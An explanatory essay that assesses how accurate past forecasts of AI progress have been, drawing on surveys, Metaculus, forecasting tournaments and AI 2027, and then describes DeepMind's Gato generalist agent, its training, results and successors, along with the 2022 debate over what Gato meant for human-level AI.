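The medians come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, which uses a version of the database that excludes duplicates and survey results. This left 65 predictions, including only six recent ones each from futurists and others, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The groups seem to differ, so the data no longer suggest that experts and laypeople guess in the same way. This difference doesn't show that the experts are accurate, and the AGI researchers' early dates may reflect who chooses to work on AGI.

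AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a subtler problem in Armstrong and Sotala's comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed. Half of those six are 10-year predictions, compared with a third of all nine. Failed predictions are therefore bound to be shorter than average, and if they look the same as the whole set, people must have changed how far ahead they predict.

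It can also be reasonable to say "thirty years" in every decade. Someone who thinks AI has a 2.3% chance of arriving in any given year, and learns nothing new, will give a median of 30 years every time they are asked. Repeating the forecast is still a bad sign, because researchers ought to have learned something in the meantime.

The earliest public predictions were too optimistic. The database has six from before 1980, all of which put human-level AI less than 30 years away, and all were wrong. But the median estimate among the 63 respondents to Donald Michie's 1973 poll was 50 years. People who volunteer a prediction in public tend to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys, so a collection of famous failed predictions makes the field's past opinion look more optimistic than it was.

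### Thirty-two tasks

The 2016 AI Impacts survey can be scored more carefully, because it asked about 32 narrow tasks as well as HLMI. Alexander reviewed these tasks in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023. Of the median dates he could judge, six had been too early and six too late. Only one outcome fell outside the respondents' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, but it had not. They had also given AI even odds of writing a good high-school history essay by 2023, the year Alexander thought it succeeded.

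In February 2023, another grader gave the median answers a Brier score of 0.21, counting a task as achieved only if someone had publicly done it. The survey had called a task feasible if a top laboratory could do it within a year, so the grader used the probability for 5.5 years after the survey instead of 6.5. Respondents had given only three points for each task, and the grader rounded down to the nearest one. For the essay task, respondents had given a 10% chance within two years and 50% within seven, so the grader counted the forecast as 10%.

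By this count, AI had achieved ten tasks, compared with the roughly nine that respondents had expected. The score would have worsened to 0.26 if every forecast had been 1.5 times slower, and to 0.29 if every forecast had been 1.5 times faster. The respondents therefore had no obvious bias in either direction, at least up to early 2023.

The result is fragile, however, because graders disagree about which tasks AI had completed. The February grader decided that AI had not yet written a good essay, because a teacher had given low marks to two of ChatGPT's attempts. The forecast for this task was 10%, so it adds 0.01 to the total if AI failed and 0.81 if it succeeded. Reversing that one judgement raises the average over 32 tasks from 0.21 to nearly 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for every task.

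Other tasks raised similar disputes. DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of human StarCraft players, but not the very best. Language models could write a sorting program in Python, but they had been trained on many such programs, whereas the survey described a system given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples. No leading laboratory seems to have seriously tried Angry Birds. The survey asked what a laboratory could do if it chose to, so the Angry Birds forecast, which looks like the respondents' worst, may have been correct.

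### Predicting the past

AI Impacts asked about the same tasks again in the summer of 2022, and the answers were much less accurate. The poker program Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, yet the median respondent expected AI to reach that level in 2027. Alexander dates two other achievements to 2021, sorting unfamiliar objects into classes and writing a program like the Python one above, but respondents expected both in 2025.

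Respondents may have assumed that the questions about tasks AI could already do meant something harder, since surveys don't usually ask for forecasts of things that have already happened. Alexander checked this with five tasks that AI achieved only when ChatGPT came out, three months after the survey ended. Respondents had also expected these to take between four and ten years. Across the list, the order in which they expected AI to master the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

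His explanation is that people who have no real model of a problem choose a waiting time that sounds reasonable. They give a task that seems hard but not hopeless about six years, whether they are asked in 2016 or 2022. If AI then achieves the task in 2023, the first group looks much more accurate than the second, though both reasoned the same way. The data partly fit this explanation. In the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the typical task moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had simply repeated their old waiting times.

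Some of the apparent mistakes depend on how strictly one reads the tasks. A member of the AI Impacts team argued that language models shouldn't count for the sorting tasks, and a respondent who agreed would have been right to say those tasks were still in the future. But this doesn't justify the answers on the ChatGPT tasks as a group, since most of those tasks were about answering questions.

### When accuracy is the aim

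AI researchers are not selected for forecasting skill and gain little by forecasting accurately. Metaculus is a website where members compete to make accurate forecasts, and its combined forecast gives more weight to people with good records. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on the site about AI progress, with prize money. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023.

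Overall, the forecasts neither overestimated nor underestimated progress, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Models did better on benchmarks than Metaculus had predicted, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than predicted. Economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, were also slightly lower than predicted. Prieto doubts that all of these measures matter. For instance, one question was about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

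About 70% of the Metaculus forecasts about AI did better than spreading the probability evenly over all the possible answers. Metaculus's scoring rule for these questions gives an even spread a score of zero. The AI forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for the site as a whole, possibly because the AI questions were harder.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts by superforecasters and experts in a 2022 tournament about threats to humanity. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to AI achievements that later happened.

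| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (a broad exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did worse. Anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all four forecasts wrong, so the errors aren't independent. The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines did.

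Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in neither group beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat the extrapolation.

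The Olympiad result also makes the 2016 survey look less accurate than it did in 2023. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, by 2051. The Olympiad is for school pupils, so the two contests are not equivalent, but 2051 now looks decades too late.

Forecasters can learn from such surprises. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, had underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU in an earlier forecasting contest. In July 2022 he made new forecasts for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* compares them with the results. Both results were close to his median forecasts, with MATH at the 41st percentile of his distribution and MMLU at the 66th.

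Other experts were still underestimating AI progress in late 2025. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's expert panel predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

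A reader objected that this score came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, each is worth nearly seven percentage points, and the best of many models will sometimes get lucky. That makes the jump less impressive, but the experts should have allowed for luck, since the question asked for the best score.

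### Where AI was slower than forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, described month by month how AI might take over its own development during 2027. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October instead of June. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

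The 65% figure weights each category of prediction equally, while averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%. The group prefers weighting by category because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which it considers less informative.

The lowest grade, which may be too harsh, was for how much AI speeds up the companies' own software research. After the scenario came out, a METR experiment found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down, so the group lowered its estimate of the speedup at the start of 2025. One author told the blog Second Thoughts that the low grade came mostly from this revision rather than from slow growth during the year.

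The grade also measures how closely events matched one scenario, not how accurate the forecasters' probabilities were. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timing was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo therefore gave about even odds that events would move more slowly. By November 2026 the group had also concluded that AI's contribution to research at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario, so a grade from one winter is limited evidence of the forecast's accuracy.

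Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the results at the end of 2025 with the median forecasts from a survey of 421 volunteers. Some of these forecasts were too high and others too low. Half of the volunteers expected HLMI by 2030, which made them much more optimistic than most AI researchers.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
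| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Scores on SWE-bench Verified also fell short of expectations, though flaws in the benchmark may partly explain this. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI had audited 138 of the problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had faulty tests that reject correct answers. A model that solved all the other problems would score about 84%, so a forecast of 88% was nearly impossible to meet legitimately.

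The boldest individual predictions were more clearly wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several, including Elon Musk's that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his project would have AGI by the end of that year, and Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems.

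Other forecasts have succeeded. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got nearly all of it right. It lists exceptions, such as his prediction that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but AI did so in 2022. Alexander, who wrote the post, worked on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so he isn't a neutral judge. Selection is also a problem, because forecasters become well known after a success, and nobody checks the forgotten scenarios from 2021.

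### Do short-range errors carry over?

The AI Futures Project assumes that progress will continue at 65% of the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI begins to take over its own development about 21 months after publication. At the slower pace this would take 21 / 0.65, or about 32 months, which moves the start from January to December 2027. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the start to mid-2028.

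This is reasonable when the nearer predictions are steps on the way to the later event and the forecaster has described the whole path. It doesn't work for the surveys. The 2022 respondents expected to wait 6.6 years on average for the five ChatGPT tasks and waited three months, so AI was 26 times faster than they expected. Dividing the 37 years they expected to wait for HLMI by 26 would have put HLMI around the start of 2024. This calculation fails because it uses only tasks that AI had already achieved and ignores those, such as folding laundry, that took longer than expected.

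The causes of these errors are a better reason to expect similar errors in HLMI forecasts. If respondents choose a number of years that feels comfortable when forecasting when AI will write a history essay, they probably do the same for HLMI, where they have even less evidence. In Epoch AI's survey, some people who underestimated progress on Cybench had called the test hard without extrapolating from past scores. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, likewise concluded from case studies that models are generally better than expert judgement. Someone persuaded by this should move survey dates earlier and give more weight to measured trends.

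However, HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the task that takes longest to automate. Up to 2023, AI progress in text and programming had been faster than the 2016 respondents expected, but progress in games and robotics had been slower. Rapid progress in mathematics doesn't bring HLMI closer if the last obstacle is physical work, unless AI also speeds up robotics research.

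People who agree about AI progress over the next year can also disagree about the next thirty. In Epoch AI's survey, those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades because he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of how close AI is to doing real work, not because he expects scores to stall. The doubling of revenue beyond the forecast is some evidence against this view, since customers presumably pay for real work, but the revenue data cover only one year.

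The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on its 38 short-range questions and the probabilities they gave to various catastrophes by 2100. The finding is about forecasts of risk, not of when human-level AI will arrive, but it makes it harder to use short-range scores to decide whose long-range views to trust.

These arguments are stronger for some forecasts than for others. Researchers, superforecasters and Metaculus users have all underestimated progress on benchmarks, which justifies earlier dates for milestones that resemble benchmarks, such as automating software engineering. For HLMI, these underestimates mainly justify a wider range of dates. Alexander warns that people tend to widen the range only on the side they already favour. In 2023 he advised expecting that in 10 to 40 years AI would be able to do everything people can, with room for error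 in both directions.

The 2022 tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, their Brier scores on the question will be 0.98 and 0.83. If he doesn't, the scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081.

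## What could Gato do, and what did its tests show?

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) report in *A Generalist Agent* that Gato used the same weights for all its tasks, from chatting to moving a robot arm. Researchers had often reused one network design for many tasks, but they usually trained separate weights for each. Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof (2025), in *Making Universal Policies Universal*, still considered Gato the agent trained on the most diverse set of decision-making tasks.

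### Turning everything into one sequence

Gato is a transformer, so DeepMind had to convert every kind of data into tokens. It split images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, ordered left to right and top to bottom. It assigned each common piece of a word a whole number from 0 to 31,999, and each button press a whole number from 0 to 1,023. These ranges overlap, so the same number can represent a piece of a word in one place and a button press in another, and the model has to infer which from the context.

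Joint torques, the turning forces at a robot's joints, can take any value between −1 and 1. The software divides this range into 1,024 equal bins and numbers them from 32,000 upwards. A torque of 0.5 lies three-quarters of the way along the range, in bin 768, so it becomes token 32,768. Sensor readings can be much larger than 1, so the software compresses them first:

F(x) = sgn(x) × log(100|x| + 1) / log(100 × 256 + 1)

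Here sgn(x) keeps the sign of x. Readings of 1, 10 and 256 become 0.45, 0.68 and 1, so the scale preserves fine distinctions between small readings and still covers large ones.

Suppose Gato is playing an Atari game on a screen of 80 by 64 pixels, as in Reed and colleagues' example. Gato divides the screen into 20 squares. A small image-processing network turns each square into a list of numbers and adds information about its position. The program adds the 20 results, then a separator token, to the end of a sequence containing the earlier screens and button presses. The transformer then gives a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one at random according to these probabilities, converts it into a button press and sends it to the game. The game produces a new screen, and the cycle repeats. A robot arm works the same way, except that each command needs several tokens.

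### Learning by imitation

During training, the model processed stretches of 1,024 tokens and adjusted its weights to give a higher probability to whatever came next. The error it tried to reduce was

loss = −Σ m × log p(token, given all earlier tokens)

where m is 1 if the token is text or an action and 0 if it is part of an image or a sensor reading. Gato therefore learned which button an expert pressed after seeing a certain screen, but it never had to predict the next screen.

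Different tasks can have the same controls and similar images, so Gato's input also has to indicate which task to do. DeepMind began a quarter of the training sequences with an extract from another episode (one full attempt) of the same task. Half of these extracts came from the end of an episode, which showed the goal. To use Gato on a control task after training, the team began the sequence with up to 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration, and Gato continued with actions that fitted the demonstration.

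Atari episodes in the training data average about 20,000 tokens, and this memory could hold only about 5% of one at a time.

The control data came mostly from specialist programs. For each Atari game, DeepMind trained a separate agent by reinforcement learning for 200 million steps and recorded about 20,000 of its episodes. For BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds with written instructions, the demonstrations came from a scripted bot with access to extra information. DeepMind then kept only the episodes that scored at least 80% of the expert return, the best average score the specialist sustained over many episodes.

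Gato learned by imitating these recordings, not by trial and error. The specialists had already explored the tasks one at a time, and Gato's training combined their results in one network. Reed and colleagues say that a system like Gato could in principle use reinforcement learning too. But with their method, someone must first produce an expert at a new control task before it can be added.

### How well it did on familiar tasks

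DeepMind scored each simulated control task on a scale where 0 is a program acting at random and 100 is the expert Gato had imitated. Gato averaged above 50 on more than 450 of 604 tasks. It had trained on all of them, so the scores measure how well one network can perform many tasks it was trained on, not how well it handles new tasks.

| Environment | Tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) | 46 | 93.2 |
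| DM Lab (3D navigation and puzzles) | 254 | 91.4 |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | 87.0 |
| DM Control Suite (simulated bodies), given their physical state | 30 | 63.6 |
| Procgen (video games with varying levels) | 16 | 60.8 |
| Atari | 51 | 30.9 |
| DM Control Suite, given only images | 28 | 26.3 |

The total of 450 depends heavily on DM Lab, which has 254 of the tasks and one of the highest averages. The total of 604 is slightly odd because the training data contains only 596 control tasks. It may include the eight text and image datasets as well.

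On Atari, Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 of the 51 games and more than doubled it in 11. Its average was still only 30.9% of the expert score, because the experts are specialist programs that play many of these games far better than people do. DeepMind also trained a model of the same size on Atari alone, and it beat the average human in 44 games. In the other seven, the experts that produced the training data were also below human level.

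Reed and colleagues take the gap between 23 and 44 as a sign that a larger Gato would do better. That is plausible if the network was too small to learn hundreds of tasks well. But these 51 games made up less than a tenth of Gato's training, so it may have scored lower because it trained on them less.

Gato scored 75% on BabyAI's hardest level. Two earlier systems scored 77% and 90%, but they had trained on that level alone, with a million demonstrations to Gato's 100,000. In Meta-World, Gato passed 50% of the expert score on 44 of 45 tasks and 80% on 35, but 90% on only three. A version with just 79 million parameters, trained only on Meta-World, succeeded in 96.6% of its attempts across all 50 tasks. These results show that one network could be fairly good at many tasks, but specialists with the same design were often better.

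The test with a real robot arm was somewhat harder, because the arm had to stack blocks whose shapes were not in the training data. Gato succeeded in 24.5% of its attempts with one set of shapes and 66.5% with another. A system trained only for stacking achieved 23% and 66%, so training on many tasks did not make Gato worse at this one.

Gato was much weaker at language. DeepMind published captions for the first few images in a test set, without selecting the best. One describes a baseball player "throwing a baseball at a pitcher", and the caption for a picture of pistachios mentions banana bread. DeepMind did hand-pick the conversations it published, but Reed and colleagues still say the replies were often superficial or factually wrong. Text made up only 6.7% of the training sequences, and images with text another 8%.

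### Did a larger model do better?

DeepMind compared versions of Gato with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. After the same number of training tokens, each larger version had a higher average score across the control environments. Larger versions also needed fewer demonstrations to adapt to stacking new shapes in simulation.

This is evidence that size helped, but three sizes are too few to show how long the improvement would last. The main comparison also used only tasks from the training data, where a larger network could improve by storing more of what the experts did, without getting better at anything new. The result also doesn't show which size would be enough for a given ability, which a forecaster would need to know to turn the trend into a date.

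### Did earlier training help with new tasks?

To test whether Gato could learn new tasks, DeepMind left four tasks out of the training data and then fine-tuned the model on each. Fine-tuning means continuing the training on a small number of examples of one task, here between one and 1,000 demonstrations. Ideally, a general agent would learn the task from a demonstration in its prompt, with no further training. Early tests of this approach in new environments produced no significant improvement, which Reed and colleagues attribute to the model's short memory.

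*A Generalist Agent* used the 364-million-parameter version of Gato to save compute. It compared four starting points: earlier training on all the data, only on data from the same environment as the test task, only on text and images, and no earlier training.

| New task | What worked best | Did text and images alone help? |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a moving cart | All data, followed by same environment only | No |
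| Assembling an object in Meta-World | All data, slightly ahead of same environment only | No, it made things worse |
| Collecting apples in the right order in DM Lab | Same environment only, with no gain from adding the rest | Yes |
| Atari boxing | No earlier training | No |

The pole and assembly tasks are the best evidence for general learning, because training on other environments helped beyond what training on the task's own environment did. Neither task required the model to process images. Training on text and images may have helped in the apple task because DM Lab's scenes look fairly natural, which would make practice at describing photographs useful.

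On the Atari game Boxing, a model that started from random weights did better than any model first trained on other data, including other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suggest that this is because Boxing looks too different from the rest of the data. They also cite earlier research that found little in common between Atari games, which differ in their images, controls and strategy. People can usually apply something they learned in one video game to another, so this is a notable failure for a system designed to be general, though it is only one game.

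DeepMind's robot experiment had a more impressive result. All of Gato's stacking data showed a red block going onto a blue one. The team spent 2 hours and 45 minutes recording 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, then fine-tuned Gato on them together with some simulated examples. Gato then succeeded in 60% of its attempts, compared with 0.5% for a model trained on the blue-on-green data alone.

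This shows that earlier training helped a great deal, but not that Atari or conversation data contributed. Gato had already been trained on about 400,000 episodes of block stacking, while the model it was compared with had been trained on none. When DeepMind separated these effects in simulation, a model trained only on stacking adapted to new shapes better than one trained on everything. A model trained only on the simulated bodies of the Control Suite also did better than the one trained on everything, both before any fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on many demonstrations.

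### How much computing power did it take?

Gato trained for a million steps, and each step processed 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That makes about 5.2 × 10¹¹ tokens. A common rule of thumb for transformers allows six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights:

training compute ≈ 6 × 1.18 × 10⁹ × 5.2 × 10¹¹ ≈ 4 × 10²¹ FLOP

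The hardware gives a rough check on the estimate. DeepMind used 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips for about four days. Each chip can do at most about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so together they could have done roughly 10²² in that time. The estimate implies that they ran at a little over a third of their maximum speed, which is plausible.

The same rule gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

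| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Gato |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gato | 2022 | 4 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | About 80 times |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | About 5,000 times |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ (estimate) | About 125,000 times |

Gato was a small model even in 2022. Its training compute was less than one two-millionth of 10²⁸ FLOP, the median for the lowest of Cotra's biological anchors. Its poor conversation is unsurprising, since it had far fewer parameters than GPT-3 and processed only about 35 billion tokens of pure text, roughly a ninth of GPT-3's total.

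DeepMind kept Gato small so that it could control a robot arm in real time. The arm needed a new command 20 times a second. To come close to that speed, the team had to cut the model's memory to a single moment and have it produce all parts of a command at once. Even then, it ran slightly too slowly.

Money was therefore not the main obstacle to a bigger Gato, but a shortage of data could have been a more serious one. There were too few Atari recordings to fill their share of the training without repeats, so the model went through each one about 40 times on average. A much larger network would probably have needed more recordings of expert play as well. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that no dataset for control tasks is as large as the web for text. They suggest learning from online videos, which show what happened but not which buttons people pressed.

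### RoboCat and training on related tasks

DeepMind's next system in this line kept Gato's design but dropped the games and conversation. In *RoboCat*, Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023) trained a model the same size as Gato on 240 tasks with real and simulated robot arms, and fine-tuned it on 13 more. RoboCat takes its goal from a picture of the finished result, such as an apple in a bowl, instead of from a demonstration.

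They also trained a version of RoboCat on a narrower set of building tasks. The full RoboCat did better on those tasks than the narrow version, and it learned some new tasks more easily. Gato's tests had mostly failed to show this gain. However, the additional tasks were all robot manipulation and came with more data, so the result supports training on many related tasks more than training on everything.

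The narrow version of RoboCat succeeded in 88% of its attempts at Gato's blue-on-green test after fine-tuning on the same 500 demonstrations, compared with 60% for Gato. It also had a better image encoder and used goal pictures, so the choice of training tasks can't explain all of the improvement. On the standard benchmark for stacking red on blue, the full RoboCat and Gato performed almost equally, averaging 80% and 78%.

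RoboCat could also produce some of its own training data. The team fine-tuned it on 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations of a new task, let it practise on real robots, and added the recordings to the data for the next version. In a small experiment with four tasks, the next version did better when trained on both the recordings and the human demonstrations than on the demonstrations alone. People still started and stopped each round, and the model did not learn while it was acting.

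Other robots and some tasks remained difficult. Without demonstrations, RoboCat never succeeded with an unfamiliar three-fingered hand. After 1,000 demonstrations, it lifted a gear with the hand 86% of the time. With the same number of demonstrations, it fit the wooden shapes of a toddler's toy into matching holes only 13% of the time.

### Starting from a language model

Later projects mostly stopped training generalist agents from scratch and instead started with a model already trained on text and images from the web. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization* (2026) groups Gato with RT-2 and OpenVLA, two robot models that started this way and, like Gato, output movements as tokens.

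In *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) measured how much this helps. Their Apple system, GEA, controls robots, games and phone apps. They compared small versions trained on all of these domains, on one domain at a time, and without starting from a model already trained on web data.

| Test (success rate or score, %) | All domains | One domain only | No web-based start |
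|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm with new instructions and background | 48.0 | 35.5 | 0.0 |
| Picking up objects in unfamiliar houses | 57.0 | 54.5 | 9.0 |
| BabyAI | 84.7 | 82.1 | 44.4 |
| Phone apps | 50.5 | 48.9 | 14.1 |
| Procgen games | 24.5 | 23.7 | 7.4 |

Training across domains helped every time, but usually by less than three points. The exception was the robot arm, and GEA had far more data from other robots than from other games or apps. Starting from a pretrained model added 17 to 48 points. In Gato's tests, by contrast, earlier training on text and images helped with only one of four new tasks. GEA started from a much stronger language and vision model, which may explain the difference.

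Szot and colleagues also added trial-and-error learning, which Gato lacked, by letting the full-sized GEA practise in three of its domains after it had learned by imitation. Its success rate rose from 60.5% to 82.5% at picking up objects and from 15.5% to 50% at planning household tasks, and its Procgen score rose from 36.1% to 44%. Its results in the other domains barely changed.

GEA did not practise on Atari and reached only 32.7% of the expert score there, close to the roughly 31% Gato had reached two and a half years earlier. Szot and colleagues compare this with 85% for the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, an Atari specialist that learned from recordings of both good and bad play, using the scores to tell them apart. Gato's low Atari score therefore reflects the limits of copying successful episodes more than the limits of what a single network can learn.

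### Does training on many tasks help now?

Results since 2025 are still mixed, and the gains are most reliable when the tasks have a lot in common. Hoepner and colleagues pooled data from several BabyAI agents that saw the same world but could make different moves. This raised task completion by up to 42.2% compared with using one agent's data. Each agent had only a small dataset of its own, so data from the others could help a lot.

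*Gym-V* (2026) found that training a model on a varied set of visual puzzles improved its performance on other kinds, but training on geometry, where a model can often read the answer directly from the picture, made it slightly worse at algorithmic tasks. It also found that in games that take many turns, training on one game rarely improved performance much on another and sometimes made it worse.

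A system that plays many games hasn't necessarily learned to play new ones, so *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats an unseen game as a separate test. In *D2E* (2025), a model trained on several games identified a player's actions from recordings of an unfamiliar 2D game with about 28% accuracy, compared with 12% for a specialist model. This result is encouraging, but identifying a player's actions is easier than playing.

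Part of the difficulty is that every game has its own controls. *Game-TARS* (2025) calls Gato seminal but criticises it for needing a different way of encoding actions in each domain. The Game-TARS agent and SIMA, a series of game-playing agents from Google DeepMind, use a keyboard and mouse for everything, as a person would. With common controls, an action learned in one game may mean the same thing in the next.

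How the training is organised also matters. In *SEAgent* (2025), a single agent trained on several computer programs at once did worse than specialists. The researchers then trained a specialist for each program, had one model imitate the specialists' successes, and let it practise on all the programs. That model did better than the specialists. The imitation step is very close to Gato's method, so imitating specialists may work best as preparation for trial and error.

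Robots have no standard interface like the keyboard and mouse, because their arms, hands and sensors differ. *Being-H0.5* (2026) used a common format for actions to train one model on data from different robots. The model completed some tasks on a robot without any demonstrations of those tasks on that robot, though its success rates were low. The researchers believe this is the first such result with real robots for this type of model. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) also states that large datasets from many robots can help, but that it is unclear which kinds of additional data help transfer a skill from one robot to another. According to *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, current methods still struggle when a new robot differs greatly from those in the training data.

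## What did people claim Gato meant for human-level AI?

DeepMind released its Gato paper on 12 May 2022. Within a week, a journalist, a member of the Gato team and two prominent scientists had published very different opinions of what Gato meant. DeepMind called Gato a "generalist" agent but, as The Next Web noted, did not claim it had general intelligence.

On 13 May, Tristan Greene, an editor at The Next Web, wrote the article that started the argument. He thought Gato might be the world's most advanced system for handling several kinds of data, but he compared it to a console that can store 600 games, not one game you can play in 600 ways. DeepMind had worked on AGI for over a decade and OpenAI since 2015, and in his view neither had solved the first problem, building an AI that can learn new things without training.

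Nando de Freitas replied the next day in a post that declared "The Game is Over!" but also listed unfinished work. Models had to become bigger, safer, more efficient and faster, with smarter memory, more kinds of input and "INNOVATIVE DATA". He wrote that research on these problems was needed, and gave S4, a network design for very long sequences, as an example. He gave no date. Cuthbertson (2022), in *‘The Game is Over’*, reports that the machine-learning researcher Alex Dimakis asked de Freitas how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, in which a person can't tell the machine from a human. De Freitas answered "Far still." He also called safety "probably the biggest challenge we face".

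These statements are consistent if he meant that researchers had found the right method but still had a lot to do with it. The headlines left out this distinction. Cuthbertson's article appeared in The Independent on 23 May under the headline "Google's DeepMind says it is on verge of achieving human-level AI". DeepMind had announced nothing of the kind. De Freitas, an employee, had given his own view of the method in a thread that began with the words "My opinion". Cuthbertson also told readers that Gato just needed to be scaled up, which was only the first item on De Freitas's list.

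### One method for every task

De Freitas didn't set out his reasoning step by step, but his conclusion needs roughly these premises:

1. One network, trained in one way, can learn any task that people can turn into a sequence of tokens.
2. The network gets better at its tasks as its size, data and training compute grow.
3. The remaining obstacles, such as memory, speed and data, are scaling problems that researchers already know how to work on.

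If all three are true, more of the same work should eventually produce AGI.

Gato is good evidence for the first premise. A few years earlier, training one network on several Atari games tended to make it worse at each, and researchers had to invent special techniques to get even mediocre results. DeepMind trained Gato on Atari, robotics, photographs and conversation together without any such technique, and it was fairly good at most of its tasks. The other tasks may still have hurt its Atari play somewhat, since a version trained only on Atari played those games better.

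There was less evidence for the second premise, because DeepMind had compared only three sizes of Gato. The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* found de Freitas's hope understandable, because language models had improved greatly as they grew to hundreds of billions of parameters. Scaling up Gato in the same way looked affordable. A commenter on *A generalist agent new DeepMind publication*, a LessWrong forum discussion, estimated that training Gato would have cost about $49,000 at Google's public prices, and put the cost of PaLM, then Google's largest language model, at more than $11 million.

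The third premise is the weakest. Buying more chips is clearly a scaling problem, but "innovative data" could cover almost anything, including a new way for machines to learn from very little data. If scaling includes every discovery that AGI turns out to need, the claim can't be wrong, which makes it uninformative. The only thing de Freitas explicitly ruled out was "philosophy about symbols".

### Errors that remain as models grow

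That remark was probably aimed at Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long argued that neural networks need to be combined with symbol manipulation, which means applying explicit rules to symbols, as algebra and ordinary software do. Marcus responded in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence* on the day he read the thread. He argued, roughly, that the best systems of 2022 made mistakes that no person who understood the task would make. He said critics had described the same kinds of mistakes as early as 1988, and that developers had since increased networks from millions of parameters to trillions without eliminating them. He concluded that greater size was not fixing the problem and that something else must be missing.

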